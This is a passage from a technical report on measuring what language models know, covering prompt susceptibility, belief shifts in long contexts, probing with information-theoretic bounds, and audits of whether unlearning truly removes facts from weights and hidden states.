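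For answers in words, the cost can be calculated from the angle between their vectors, but as with similarity-adjusted surprisal, this risks treating "350" and "450" as almost identical. For the rating scale, the cost function as printed assigns zero cost to answers that are off the scale, so a context that made the model refuse to give a rating would count as having reached the target, whatever the target was.

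The experiments compare TPS with the model's top answer and compare versions of TPS with each other, but they don't compare TPS with KL divergence. They show that a finer measure can detect effects that don't change the top answer. When Nguyen and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 500 false statements about countries' official languages, TPS was generally higher when the model adopted the false answer, but some statements had a high TPS even though the model didn't adopt their answer.

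In another experiment, they put ten invented reviews of a film in the prompt, nine positive and one negative, and moved the negative review through all ten positions. The version of TPS that uses distances between ratings showed that the negative review had more influence at the beginning or end than in the middle. This pattern appeared in four sizes of Qwen model and was less clear in a Gemma model. The top rating did not show the pattern, and basic TPS showed it less clearly. KL divergence might have detected it, since it also uses the whole distribution.

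Opposite shifts in a signed score cancel when averaged. Nguyen and colleagues asked the Qwen model to place sentences from British party manifestos on a left-to-right scale, with the experts' rating as the target. For sentences on social issues, adding detailed definitions to the prompt moved the model towards the experts by an average of only 0.011. The standard deviation was about 0.31, so the definitions often changed individual ratings considerably, in both directions. KL divergences are never negative, so they can't cancel, which is a good reason to report both measures. TPS also needs a finite list of answers, so it can't be applied directly to free text.

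### What low susceptibility shows about stored knowledge

Low susceptibility can mean that the model knows the fact well, and the Pythia results give some support to this reading, but other things can produce the same score. The model may keep giving the same wrong answer whatever the context, which was also a problem for Pezeshkpour's KL score. It may be bad at using its prompt, which Du and colleagues suggest as a reason why assertive contexts had less effect on the smallest models. It may also refuse to answer. A model that declines every question about Harry Potter after unlearning has a susceptibility of zero on those questions, and so does a model that has memorized the books.

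A model may also simply have a general tendency to trust its memory over its prompt. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, found that they could control this tendency with a single number. They gave models a false context such as "The capital of France is London", asked for the capital, and told the model either to ignore the context or to use only the context. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on this task and then looked for one direction u in its hidden states that distinguished the two instructions. At layer 16 of the network, they replaced the part of the hidden state h that lies along u with a fixed amount k:

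h′ = h − (u · h)u + ku

With k = 6 the model tends to answer "London", and with k = −6 it tends to answer "Paris". Minder and colleagues counted a success only if the model gave the right answer in both cases. Without any instruction in the prompt, setting k succeeded on 83% of examples, compared with 95% when the same model received the instruction in words. The direction also worked 73% of the time in a version of the model that had never been trained on the task.

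If this control worked perfectly, susceptibility would be near zero at k = −6, because the model would answer from memory whatever the context, and high at k = 6. The weights are identical in both cases, and the model can still produce "Paris", so susceptibility can change greatly without any change in stored knowledge. The control is less reliable in some other versions of the model, and it works best when the model can copy its answer directly from the context.

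Ordinary finetuning could accidentally move a model along the same direction. For example, training on documents that always contradict the prompt might teach a model to ignore prompts in general. Measuring susceptibility on unrelated facts and on invented entities, before and after the intervention, would help to detect this. The model has no stored facts about an invented entity, so if susceptibility falls as much there as it does for the target fact, the intervention has probably changed how the model treats prompts. If it falls only for the target fact and closely related facts, that would be better evidence that the fact itself is more firmly stored.

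High susceptibility is ambiguous too. A model may know a fact and still follow the prompt because it was trained to rely on documents the user provides. It may also follow a claim in the prompt only until someone challenges that claim.

### When statements and actions move apart

The contexts so far have been a sentence or a few reviews, but a model used as an assistant may collect many pages of conversation and reading. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured how this affects what models say and do. They asked a model for its position on an issue before and after a long task, in which it debated another model, faced ten rounds of persuasion, read up to 80,000 words of political writing, or did its own research online. To measure behaviour, they gave the model tasks in which each choice implied a position. For example, choosing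 a vegan restaurant would suggest support for veganism. Another language model judged which position the choice reflected.

| Model and task | Stated positions that changed (%) | Actions that changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7 | 40.6 |
| GPT-5, persuasion | 72.7 | 43.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, debate | 24.9 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| GPT-5, research | 1.7 | 9.9 |

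The abstract describes the changes in behaviour as aligned with the changes in stated belief, but the results section calls them partially misaligned, which fits the table better. In debate, GPT-5 changed its statements more than its actions, while Claude did the opposite. Under persuasion, stated positions mostly changed in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A researcher who stopped after two rounds, or who recorded only statements, would have underestimated the total effect.

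Even if 40% of statements and 40% of actions changed, the changes could be on entirely different questions, so equal percentages would not show that statements and actions agree. A better test would pair each statement with the action on the same issue, or calculate separate susceptibility scores for the mutual information between context and statement and between context and action.

Changes in a model's stated positions also need a control, because some models switch position without much reason. *Persuasion Propagation* (Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, changed its position on a controversial claim in about 80% of trials in which nobody used a persuasive tactic. The best tactic raised this only to about 90%, although more of the changes lasted. Agents also spent 56% longer on an unrelated web research task after a persuasive conversation than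 after a neutral one, whether or not they had changed their stated position. The rate at which agents changed position did not reliably predict the size of any change in behaviour, but the behaviour was very noisy, so the study could have missed a modest relationship.

Long contexts can also shift a model's answer without stating it, whereas the sentences in the Pythia experiment stated the answer. Geng and colleagues blanked out the 200 sentences in each text that were closest in meaning to the question's topic. After reading these altered conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed its stated position 90% of the time. Blanking out relevant sentences had no consistent effect on DeepSeek V3.1, the other model they tested. Geng and colleagues conclude that the shifts come more from a text's general framing than from particular pieces of information, though their matching method could have missed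 relevant sentences.

It is hard to tell whether this kind of influence changes a model's knowledge or its output preferences. Geng and colleagues measured only statements and actions, and they caution that a model's internal beliefs may not match either.

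## Measuring what hidden states carry

A model computes its statements and its choices from the same hidden states, so researchers also look for knowledge there. They usually train a *probe*, a small model that predicts some property from hidden states. For example, a probe might predict whether a statement about Harry Potter is true. The researcher collects statements known to be true or false, records the hidden state at the end of each one, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. If the probe does well before an intervention and badly afterwards, the knowledge may be gone, depending on what the probe's score measures.

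### From a probe's loss to bits

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information. Let Y be the property, Z the hidden state, and q(y | z) the probability that the probe gives to label y. The probe's loss is its average surprisal for the correct labels, and it sets a lower bound:

I(Y;Z) ≥ H(Y) − loss

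The bound holds because the loss equals the true remaining uncertainty, H(Y|Z), plus the average KL divergence from the true label probabilities to the probe's. That KL divergence can't be negative, so apart from sampling error, a bad probe can only make the estimate too low. The loss has to be measured on examples outside the probe's training set, because a probe can memorise its training labels.

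In the earlier example, half the statements were true and a reading of the hidden state was right nine times out of ten, which gave 0.53 bits. For a probe that is equally accurate and always gives its chosen label a probability of 0.90, the lower bound on the information that the hidden states carry about the label is also 0.53 bits. Overconfidence lowers this bound even if accuracy stays the same. If the probe always gave its choice a probability of 0.99, its loss would rise from 0.469 to 0.677 bits and the bound would fall to 0.32 bits.

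The error rate e alone also gives a bound. For two labels, a result called Fano's inequality says that

I(Y;Z) ≥ H(Y) − h(e), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

With balanced labels and a 10% error rate, the result is again 0.53 bits, whatever probabilities the probe reports. The true figure can be higher. If the probe's only errors were calling true statements false, its true-or-false answers alone would carry 0.61 bits.

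### Why the true quantity is a poor target

A better probe gives a tighter bound, so anyone estimating the true mutual information should use the best probe they can train. But Pimentel and colleagues show that knowing the true value would reveal almost nothing about the model. By the data processing inequality, hidden states can't carry more information about a property than the text the model computed them from. If no two texts produce the same hidden states, which is very likely with vectors of hundreds of numbers, a decoder with unlimited computing power could recover the text from them. The hidden states then carry exactly as much information about the property as the text does.

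A decoder with knowledge of the books can determine from the words "Harry Potter's owl is called Hedwig" whether the statement is true. The true mutual information between the hidden states and the statement's truth is therefore one bit, whether the model was trained on the books, has unlearned them, or was never trained on them. No unlearning method could lower it without removing information that distinguishes different texts.

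Pimentel and colleagues' estimates show how far practice is from this limit. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, in eleven languages. In English, the part of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The probes left 0.23 bits of uncertainty with BERT's hidden states and 0.39 with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the languages. In Basque, it left 0.06 bits more uncertainty than fastText. The true uncertainty can't be higher with BERT, because its hidden states identify both the word and its context. The estimates depended on what the probes learned from limited data.

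### Information that a limited decoder can use

One remedy is to measure how much information a particular kind of decoder can extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepting an enemy's coded messages. In Shannon's sense, the messages contain the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are useless to someone who can't decrypt them.

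Xu and colleagues choose a family V of allowed decoders, such as all linear probes, and define the usable information as

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

Here H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest average surprisal that any decoder in V can reach with the hidden state, and H_V(Y) is the lowest that any decoder in V can reach without it. If V contains every possible decoder, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z) is ordinary mutual information.

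Suppose two entries of a hidden state are each 0 or 1 at random, and a statement is true when exactly one of them is 1. Together the entries determine whether the statement is true, so the mutual information between them and its truth value is one bit. But no linear probe can get its loss below one bit, so the linearly usable information is zero. If a later layer stores the truth value as a single entry, the linearly usable information rises to one bit. Processing can therefore increase usable information, so the data processing inequality doesn't hold for it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about representations that encode a property in a highly nonlinear way.

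Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that for simple enough families the estimation error shrinks as the number of examples grows, typically halving when that number quadruples. But the amount of usable information depends on V. If an unlearned model has no linearly usable information about a fact, a nonlinear probe may still find some.

### Separating what the probe learned from what the model knew

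A powerful probe can also learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving the probe a second task, the control task, with meaningless labels. For parts of speech, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on the control task only by memorising each word's tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

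A linear probe on hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 language model, scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored about the same on real tags (97.3%) but much higher on random ones (92.8%), so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because a probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer.

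*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the way to tell whether a representation encodes a property. Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language, and that choosing probes for it favours ones that may miss information. For facts, a simpler way to guard against memorisation by the probe is to test it on people or places that were not in its training set.

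Control labels can also rule out a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning would work when inserted into another run of the model. States from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. Each probe was scored by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The real probes beat the controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. Similarly, shuffling labels within each topic would test whether a probe detects more than the topic.

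Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the probe's effort directly. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first batch of labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on that batch, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. After each batch, they retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far. The total number of bits sent is the *description length*. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains, this is a sum of surprisals, each calculated before the probe has trained on that label.

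Suppose a probe predicts 1,000 balanced true-or-false labels from each of two sets of hidden states, and its loss eventually falls to 0.2 bits per label on both. On the first set, the probe reaches that loss after 100 examples, so the description length is 100 + 900 × 0.2 = 280 bits. On the second, the probe learns nothing until it has seen 800 examples, so the description length is 800 + 200 × 0.2 = 840 bits, even though the final accuracy could be identical. In Voita and Titov's experiment on ELMo's first layer, a probe scored 97.5% on real parts of speech and 91.9% on random tags, but the description lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits.

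A total of this kind keeps growing with the number of labels, so it allows comparison only between datasets of equal size. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, propose a measure without this drawback. They consider a learner that has seen a limited set of examples d, and ask how much the hidden state helps it to predict new labels:

I_θ(Z → Y | d) = H_θ(Y | d) − H_θ(Y | Z, d)

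The first term is the learner's average surprisal on real data without the hidden state, and the second is its average surprisal with it. In their probing set-up, the result is zero before the learner has seen any examples. With unlimited data, the result approaches the true mutual information if the learner can represent the true relationship, and the usable information otherwise.

This quantity can be negative, because information can mislead a learner. Suppose two fair coins are unrelated, but the learner starts out believing that they match two times out of three. Seeing the first coin raises the learner's average surprisal about the second from 1 bit to 1.085, so the information is −0.085 bits. Pimentel and Cotterell also found negative values with real models. Probes trained on very few examples of grammatical relations made worse predictions from the hidden states of models like BERT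 than from simple label counts, and the hidden states helped only once there was more data.

The learning curve is the most useful result for comparing a model before and after an intervention, with the same type of probe and the same examples used for both versions. The researcher should also report the edited model's results with both the old probe and a fresh one trained on the edited model. Suppose an edit merely reverses the direction in which hidden states encode truth. A balanced probe trained on the original model would drop from 90% accuracy to 10%, while a fresh probe would still reach 90%, because the edit changed the format of the information without making it harder to extract.

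### The logit lens

The *logit lens* avoids the problem of a probe that learns the task, because it involves no training. Normally only the last hidden state goes through the model's final normalisation and output matrix. The logit lens puts a hidden state from an earlier layer ℓ through the same two steps:

p_ℓ = softmax(W · normalise(h(ℓ)))

where W is the output matrix. This gives a next-token distribution for every layer, and so a surprisal for the answer at every layer. Suppose that after an unlearning method, the original answer has probability 0.60 at layer 20 and 0.05 at the last layer. Its surprisal rises from 0.74 to 4.32 bits between the two, which suggests that the later layers suppress an answer that the earlier ones still produce.

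In Xu and colleagues' terms, the logit lens is a family with a single decoder, so it can miss much of what a hidden state carries. Early layers may encode the answer in a format that the output matrix can't decode, and a state may carry a fact that the model isn't about to output as the next word. A clear answer at a middle layer is therefore informative, but gibberish there is only weak evidence that the answer is absent.

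### Forgetting only in the last layer

In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) built a model that passes output tests while its internal features stay the same. They worked with image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch for comparison. A classifier has an *encoder*, which turns an image into features, and a *head*, the last layer or few layers, which turns those features into a choice of class.

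Their method, *head distillation*, trains only the model's head. It takes the original model's logits, sets the logit of the class to be forgotten to minus infinity, and trains the head to reproduce the resulting probabilities. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this took 6.2 seconds, about 30 to 60 times faster than other unlearning methods. Although every feature in its encoder was unchanged, the model no longer chose the forgotten class. Of the six methods compared, head distillation also came closest to the retrained reference on a membership inference attack, which guesses from a model's outputs whether an image was in its training data, and second closest in JS divergence.

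Jeon and colleagues tested how easily the class could be recovered from other unlearned models. They froze each model's encoder, replaced its head with a new, random one, and trained that head on 2% of the original training data, including images from the forgotten class. Accuracy on new images of that class reached no more than 41% with the retrained reference's encoder, but was over 82% with the encoders from three published unlearning methods. This comparison is essential because even an encoder that had never seen the class supported some recognition of it.

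The *Information Difference Index* (IDI) turns this comparison into a number. Let Y be 1 if an image belongs to the forgotten class and 0 otherwise. For each layer, Jeon and colleagues estimate the mutual information between the features and Y by training a fresh copy of the later layers to extract it. They do this for the original, unlearned and retrained models, and calculate

IDI = Σ (I_unlearned − I_retrained) / Σ (I_original − I_retrained)

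where both sums run over the layers. Suppose a network has two layers, with 0.90 and 0.80 bits in the original model, 0.85 and 0.65 in the unlearned one, and 0.70 and 0.40 in the retrained one. The index is (0.15 + 0.25) / (0.20 + 0.40) = 0.67, so two thirds of the excess information is still there. A model that matches the retrained reference scores 0, and head distillation scores 1, because its encoder is the original encoder.

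Some published methods were not much better than head distillation. On CIFAR-10, SALUN had an index of 0.94. On the much larger ImageNet, Jeon and colleagues removed five classes with CF-5, which finetunes only the last five layers. This took 82 minutes, while retraining took more than 44 hours. The membership attack flagged 10.2% of the forgotten images as training data, close to the 9.4% for the retrained reference. The index was still high, at 0.701. This is unsurprising, since CF-5 doesn't change the earlier layers, but the output tests didn't reveal it.

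The index compares usable information rather than mutual information itself, because its estimator, InfoNCE, gives a lower bound that depends on what the added network can learn. Xu and colleagues point out that estimates of this type can't exceed the logarithm of the number of examples in a batch, but that limit doesn't matter for a yes-or-no label, which carries at most one bit. A more practical weakness is that the index sums across layers, so a model with too much information at one layer and too little at another could score zero.

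The index also requires a retrained model as a reference. If none is available, Jeon and colleagues suggest using another unlearned model, but then a score of zero means only that the two models are alike.

### Splitting the information into removed and residual parts

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) applies a related idea to language models. Its main tests use TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented author profiles. A model first learns the profiles and then has to forget some of them, called the forget set. Y is a label for whether a text belongs to the forget set. B is the text's hidden state in the original model, and U is its hidden state in the unlearned model.

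*Partial information decomposition* divides what B and U together say about Y into four parts: what only B provides, what only U provides, what both provide (*redundant* information), and what emerges only from combining them. Goel and colleagues call the first part unlearned knowledge and the redundant part residual knowledge. The parts have to satisfy

I(Y;B) = unique to B + redundant

To estimate the redundant part, Goel and colleagues train one linear probe on B and another on U, with a penalty whenever the two give different predictions for the same text. The residual knowledge is H(Y) minus the average loss of the two probes. If the labels are binary and balanced, H(Y) is 1 bit, so an average loss of 0.60 bits gives a residual of 0.40 bits. If B alone carries 0.90 bits, the other 0.50 bits count as removed.

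The table below shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Forget quality tests how closely the unlearned model's outputs resemble those of a model trained without the forget set. The last column is the sum of the two parts.

| Method | Forget quality | Removed (bits) | Residual (bits) | Sum (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
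| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retrained reference | 1.00 | – | 0.002 | – |

SimNPO and RMU look equally good when judged by the model's outputs, but RMU left less residual information. The methods ranked in the same order in a Gemma and a Qwen model. Residual information also predicted how well two attacks on the unlearned models worked, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.71, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a membership inference test.

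By the equation above, the two parts should add up to I(Y;B), which depends only on the original model and so should be the same for every method. However, the sums range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. Since they differ by as much as 0.26 bits, the gap of 0.06 between SimNPO and RMU means little by itself, although the contrast between 0.41 and 0.08 is harder to dismiss.

Goel and colleagues justify their use of probes with a version of Fano's inequality that is also faulty. As printed, it says that a probe's error rate is at least

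(H(Y) − I(Y;Z) − log 2) / log 2

With two labels, H(Y) can't exceed log 2, so this expression is never above zero and would allow a perfect probe even if the hidden states carried no information. With balanced labels, the binary-entropy form given earlier requires an error rate of 50% if the hidden states carry no information, at least about 33% if they carry 0.08 bits, and at least about 14% if they carry 0.41 bits.

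A low residual is weaker evidence than a high one. Goel and colleagues suggest that a residual near zero could certify unlearning, but they also describe their estimate as a lower bound. Even when that bound is near zero, the model may still hold plenty of information that linear probes on the final layer can't extract.

An average over texts can also hide individual failures. In Goel and colleagues' examples, the probes gave a question about one author's popular book a 0.95 probability of belonging to the forget set in the original model, but only 0.17 in the unlearned one. For a question about another author's writing style, the probability fell only from 0.92 to 0.85.

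### Recognising the topic without knowing the fact

Both audits predict whether an input belongs to the forget set. For a language model, membership in that set is different from the input's topic and from whether the model knows the answer. A probe could separate Harry Potter passages from news articles by detecting words about wizards, and it would work just as well on a model that had never been trained on the books.

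The retrained reference partly answers this objection. The IDI subtracts the information the reference carries, so information about topic alone adds nothing to the score. In Goel and colleagues' audit, the reference had a residual of only 0.002 bits, which suggests that topic did little to distinguish the forget set in TOFU, where every profile describes an invented author. The objection applies fully when the forget set has a distinctive subject and there is no retrained model. In that case, texts on the same subject that were never in the training data would make a better comparison group.

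Unlearning can itself create a signal that probes detect. If a model learns to refuse all questions about certain authors, a probe on its hidden states can identify those questions from the upcoming refusal. A probe on the original model may identify the same questions because the text is familiar to that model. The two probes would agree, and the audit would count the agreement as residual knowledge, although the unlearned model might have lost every fact about those authors.

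To measure the fact itself, the probe should distinguish right answers from wrong ones to the same question. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, do this with models that nobody has tried to make forget. They define a model's knowledge of a fact, relative to some way of scoring answers, as

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

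The score is *external* if it uses only the model's output probabilities and *internal* if it can also use hidden states. If an internal score gives a higher K than any external one, the model has what Gekhman and colleagues call hidden knowledge.

The researchers asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model, used another language model to grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. The three external scores were the answer's probability, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would call the answer true when asked. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it had read the question and a proposed answer. None of the test facts were in the probe's training data.

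One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The list had two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The answers' probabilities ranked three pairs correctly, asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

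The probe gave a higher K than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the correct answer was always among the answers it chose from, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

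This is much better evidence about facts than a membership probe can give. A preference for likely answers can't explain it, because the probe ranked first some answers that the model almost never produced. But the probe gets the right answer as part of its input, so the experiment tests recognition more than recall. Official database names may also look different from a model's guesses, and testing the probe on correct answers to other questions would show whether it responds to that difference. The knowledge is also "hidden" only from three particular external scores, with a single wording of each question, so a better way of asking might narrow the gap.

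The method works well for comparing a model before and after an intervention. If the intervention lowers K for the external scores but not for a newly trained probe, the model has probably stopped giving the answer but kept the information needed to recognise it.

### Removing information to see whether the model uses it

The other main objection to probes is that a model may not use the information they find. A hidden state might carry information about who wrote a book because it was useful at an earlier layer, even though the model's answer depends on something else. Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use requires that the model use the information, and testing this takes an experiment on the hidden states.

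A simple version starts with the direction u that a linear probe uses to make its prediction. The researcher runs the model again and, at the chosen layer, replaces the part of the hidden state that lies along u with its average value, so the hidden state no longer varies along u. The same information may still lie along other directions, so the researcher trains a new probe on the altered states, removes its direction as well, and repeats this until new probes do no better than chance. Minder and colleagues also replaced the part of the hidden state along one direction, but with a value they chose, to control how far a model trusts its prompt.

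The surprisal of the answer then shows whether the model relied on what was removed. Suppose the probability of the right answer falls from 0.80 to 0.10 after the removal, so that its surprisal rises by 3 bits. If removing the same number of random directions lowers the probability only to 0.76, a rise of 0.07 bits, the damage is specific to the directions that were chosen. Answers to unrelated questions need checking too, because the chosen directions may have carried something every answer depends on, such as the language the model is writing in.

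If the removal leaves the answer at 0.75, the model probably wasn't using that information at that point. It could still be using a copy at another token position or in a later layer, so the test should cover several positions and layers. A swap can give stronger evidence. The researcher runs the model on a question about another author, takes the part of that hidden state that lies along the probe's directions, and puts it in place of the same part here. If the model then gives the other author's answer, random damage is an unlikely explanation, because it would rarely produce that particular error.

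Information that a model doesn't use can still matter for unlearning. In the classifier with the distilled head, the features of the forgotten class barely affect the output, so a removal test on them would show little effect on that class. But the encoder is unchanged, and training a new head on a few labelled images would make the output depend on those features again.

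## Testing whether an erased fact is gone

Suppose a developer has made a model unlearn the founding year of the World Health Organization. The model now gets the year wrong, but its weights may still contain the correct one. To test whether they do, a researcher first needs an exact definition of "gone".

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define it by imagining a different history. The WHO dates from 1948. Suppose it dated from 1949 instead, and the developer trained a model on that world's text and then applied the same unlearning method. If the method removes the fact, nobody can tell from the final weights which world the model comes from. The weights may still vary because training involves chance, but the variation can't depend on the year. In symbols,

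I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the weights after training and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning.

This definition avoids the earlier problem with hidden states, where a well-informed decoder can use them to determine whether a statement is true no matter what the model has unlearned. The question "1948 or 1949?" is worded the same in both histories, so any information about which history produced the model must come from its weights.

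The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess from the rest of the training data. If that data mentions the WHO's fiftieth anniversary in 1998, the model's weights will depend on the founding year even if the model never saw the founding year itself. Deeb and Roger therefore limit the definition to questions whose answers are practically impossible to guess.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

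Nobody can rerun history, so Deeb and Roger use many independent facts instead of many histories. They split the facts that a model should have unlearned into two sets, T and V, then retrain the model on T and test it on V. If unlearning only taught the model to withhold facts of this kind, practising T should undo the habit and bring back V as well. If V is really gone, T can't restore it. Learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 gives no clue to when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain. (Zheng and colleagues' test for spurious forgetting follows the same reasoning.)

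Accuracy on V gives a lower bound on the information left in the weights. With four equally plausible options and an error rate of e, Fano's inequality becomes

I ≥ 2 − h(e) − e log₂ 3

An accuracy of 70% means that the weights carry at least 0.64 of the 2 bits per fact. An accuracy of 25% gives a lower bound of zero, so the weights could carry anywhere from none of the information to all of it.

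The main experiments used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and four sets of facts. The model had learned three of the sets in its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from unrelated subjects, and a set of questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity with no near-duplicates. The fourth, Random Birthdays, paired invented names with random birth years, which the researchers taught the model by finetuning. They divided each set into five groups of 157 facts, retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. They used plain sentences for unlearning and four-option questions for retraining and testing.

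The researchers tested three unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model to get worse at predicting the unwanted facts and better at predicting other text. RMU disrupts the hidden states that unwanted text produces. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%.

They then calculated

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model on V after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model on V after retraining)

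For facts from the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method. Even when RMU was applied so heavily that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining still recovered most of the years.

The recovery rate slightly overstates how much the model recovered because it doesn't subtract lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80% and the unlearned one 70.4%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have regained 83% of the original's lead over chance.

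Two controls support the conclusion that the facts had stayed in the weights. A model that had never seen the invented birthdays reached at most 31.2% on V after retraining on T with several training settings, so retraining on T taught it little or nothing about V.

In the other control, Deeb and Roger tested whether retraining can recover facts known to still be in the model. They taught a model the birthdays while keeping the upper half of its layers fixed, so the facts had to go into the lower half. They then unlearned some of the birthdays while keeping the lower half fixed, so unlearning could only hide them. Accuracy on those birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, while accuracy on other invented birthdays stayed at 82%. Retraining on T raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays to 83%.

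### Facts that a model learned by finetuning

The results for Random Birthdays were very different. Recovery was still high after RMU but below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. If the original model scored close to 100%, a recovery rate below 35% is about as low as the score of the model that had never seen the birthdays. By this test, those two methods had removed nearly all of the model's knowledge of the birthdays.

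Deeb and Roger suspect that finetuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. *SoK* adds that finetuned facts are prone to catastrophic forgetting, so a model might lose them during any further training, whatever the unlearning method does. Two of the most common benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, use finetuned facts, so a method that succeeds on them may still fail on facts from the original training.

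The evidence for the difference comes from a single set of finetuned facts, and a small flaw in that set changed the result. In an earlier version of Random Birthdays, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the information. After the researchers removed the duplicates, retraining no longer recovered it for gradient difference or wrong answers.

### A bit that never reaches the output

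Retraining can show that a fact survived erasure, but not where in the model it remained. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that the fact often remains in the hidden states and that only the last step of the computation suppresses it.

The three-token model from the start of this report has logits of 1.95, 0.00 and 0.69. We toss a fair coin and, if it lands heads, add a vector v to the final hidden state (after normalisation). We choose v so that the output matrix maps it to the same number, say 5, for every token.

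| Coin | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Tails | 1.95, 0.00, 0.69 | 0.70, 0.10, 0.20 |
| Heads | 6.95, 5.00, 5.69 | 0.70, 0.10, 0.20 |

Measuring the hidden state along v shows how the coin landed. The hidden state therefore carries 1 bit about the coin flip, but the output carries 0 bits because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

A real language model would have a direction that shifts every logit equally only by coincidence. Llama 2 7B has 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only 4,096 numbers in its hidden state, and a typical matrix of that shape has no such direction. A direction that shifts the logits *almost* equally is more plausible, and the theorem in the same paper is meant to cover that case.

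### The theorem and its assumptions

Let C be the context (the prompt and the answer so far), R the final hidden state, Z the next token that the model samples, and S the sensitive content of the correct answer. For a direction v, let ε measure how strongly it affects the output: a step of length 1 along v changes all the logits by a common amount, give or take at most ε. The theorem gives two bounds:

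I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S) / τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

Here μ_S is the average position along v of the hidden states with content S, and τ² is the variance of the noise around that average. N is the *entropy power*, a measure of how spread out a continuous variable is. The lower bound doesn't depend on ε, while the upper bound falls to zero as ε does. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that the output can stop leaking the information while the hidden state keeps it.

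But the bounds aren't comparable, because only the one for the output takes the context as given. Suppose a model gets one of two equally likely questions, one with the answer "yes" and the other with the answer "no", and always answers correctly. The output reveals the correct answer to someone who doesn't know which question the model got, so I(S; Z) is 1 bit. But I(S; Z | C) is zero, because the question already determines the correct answer. It is zero for *every* model in this set-up, including one that outputs every secret it stores, because the output depends only on the context and random sampling. The same is true of I(S; R | C).

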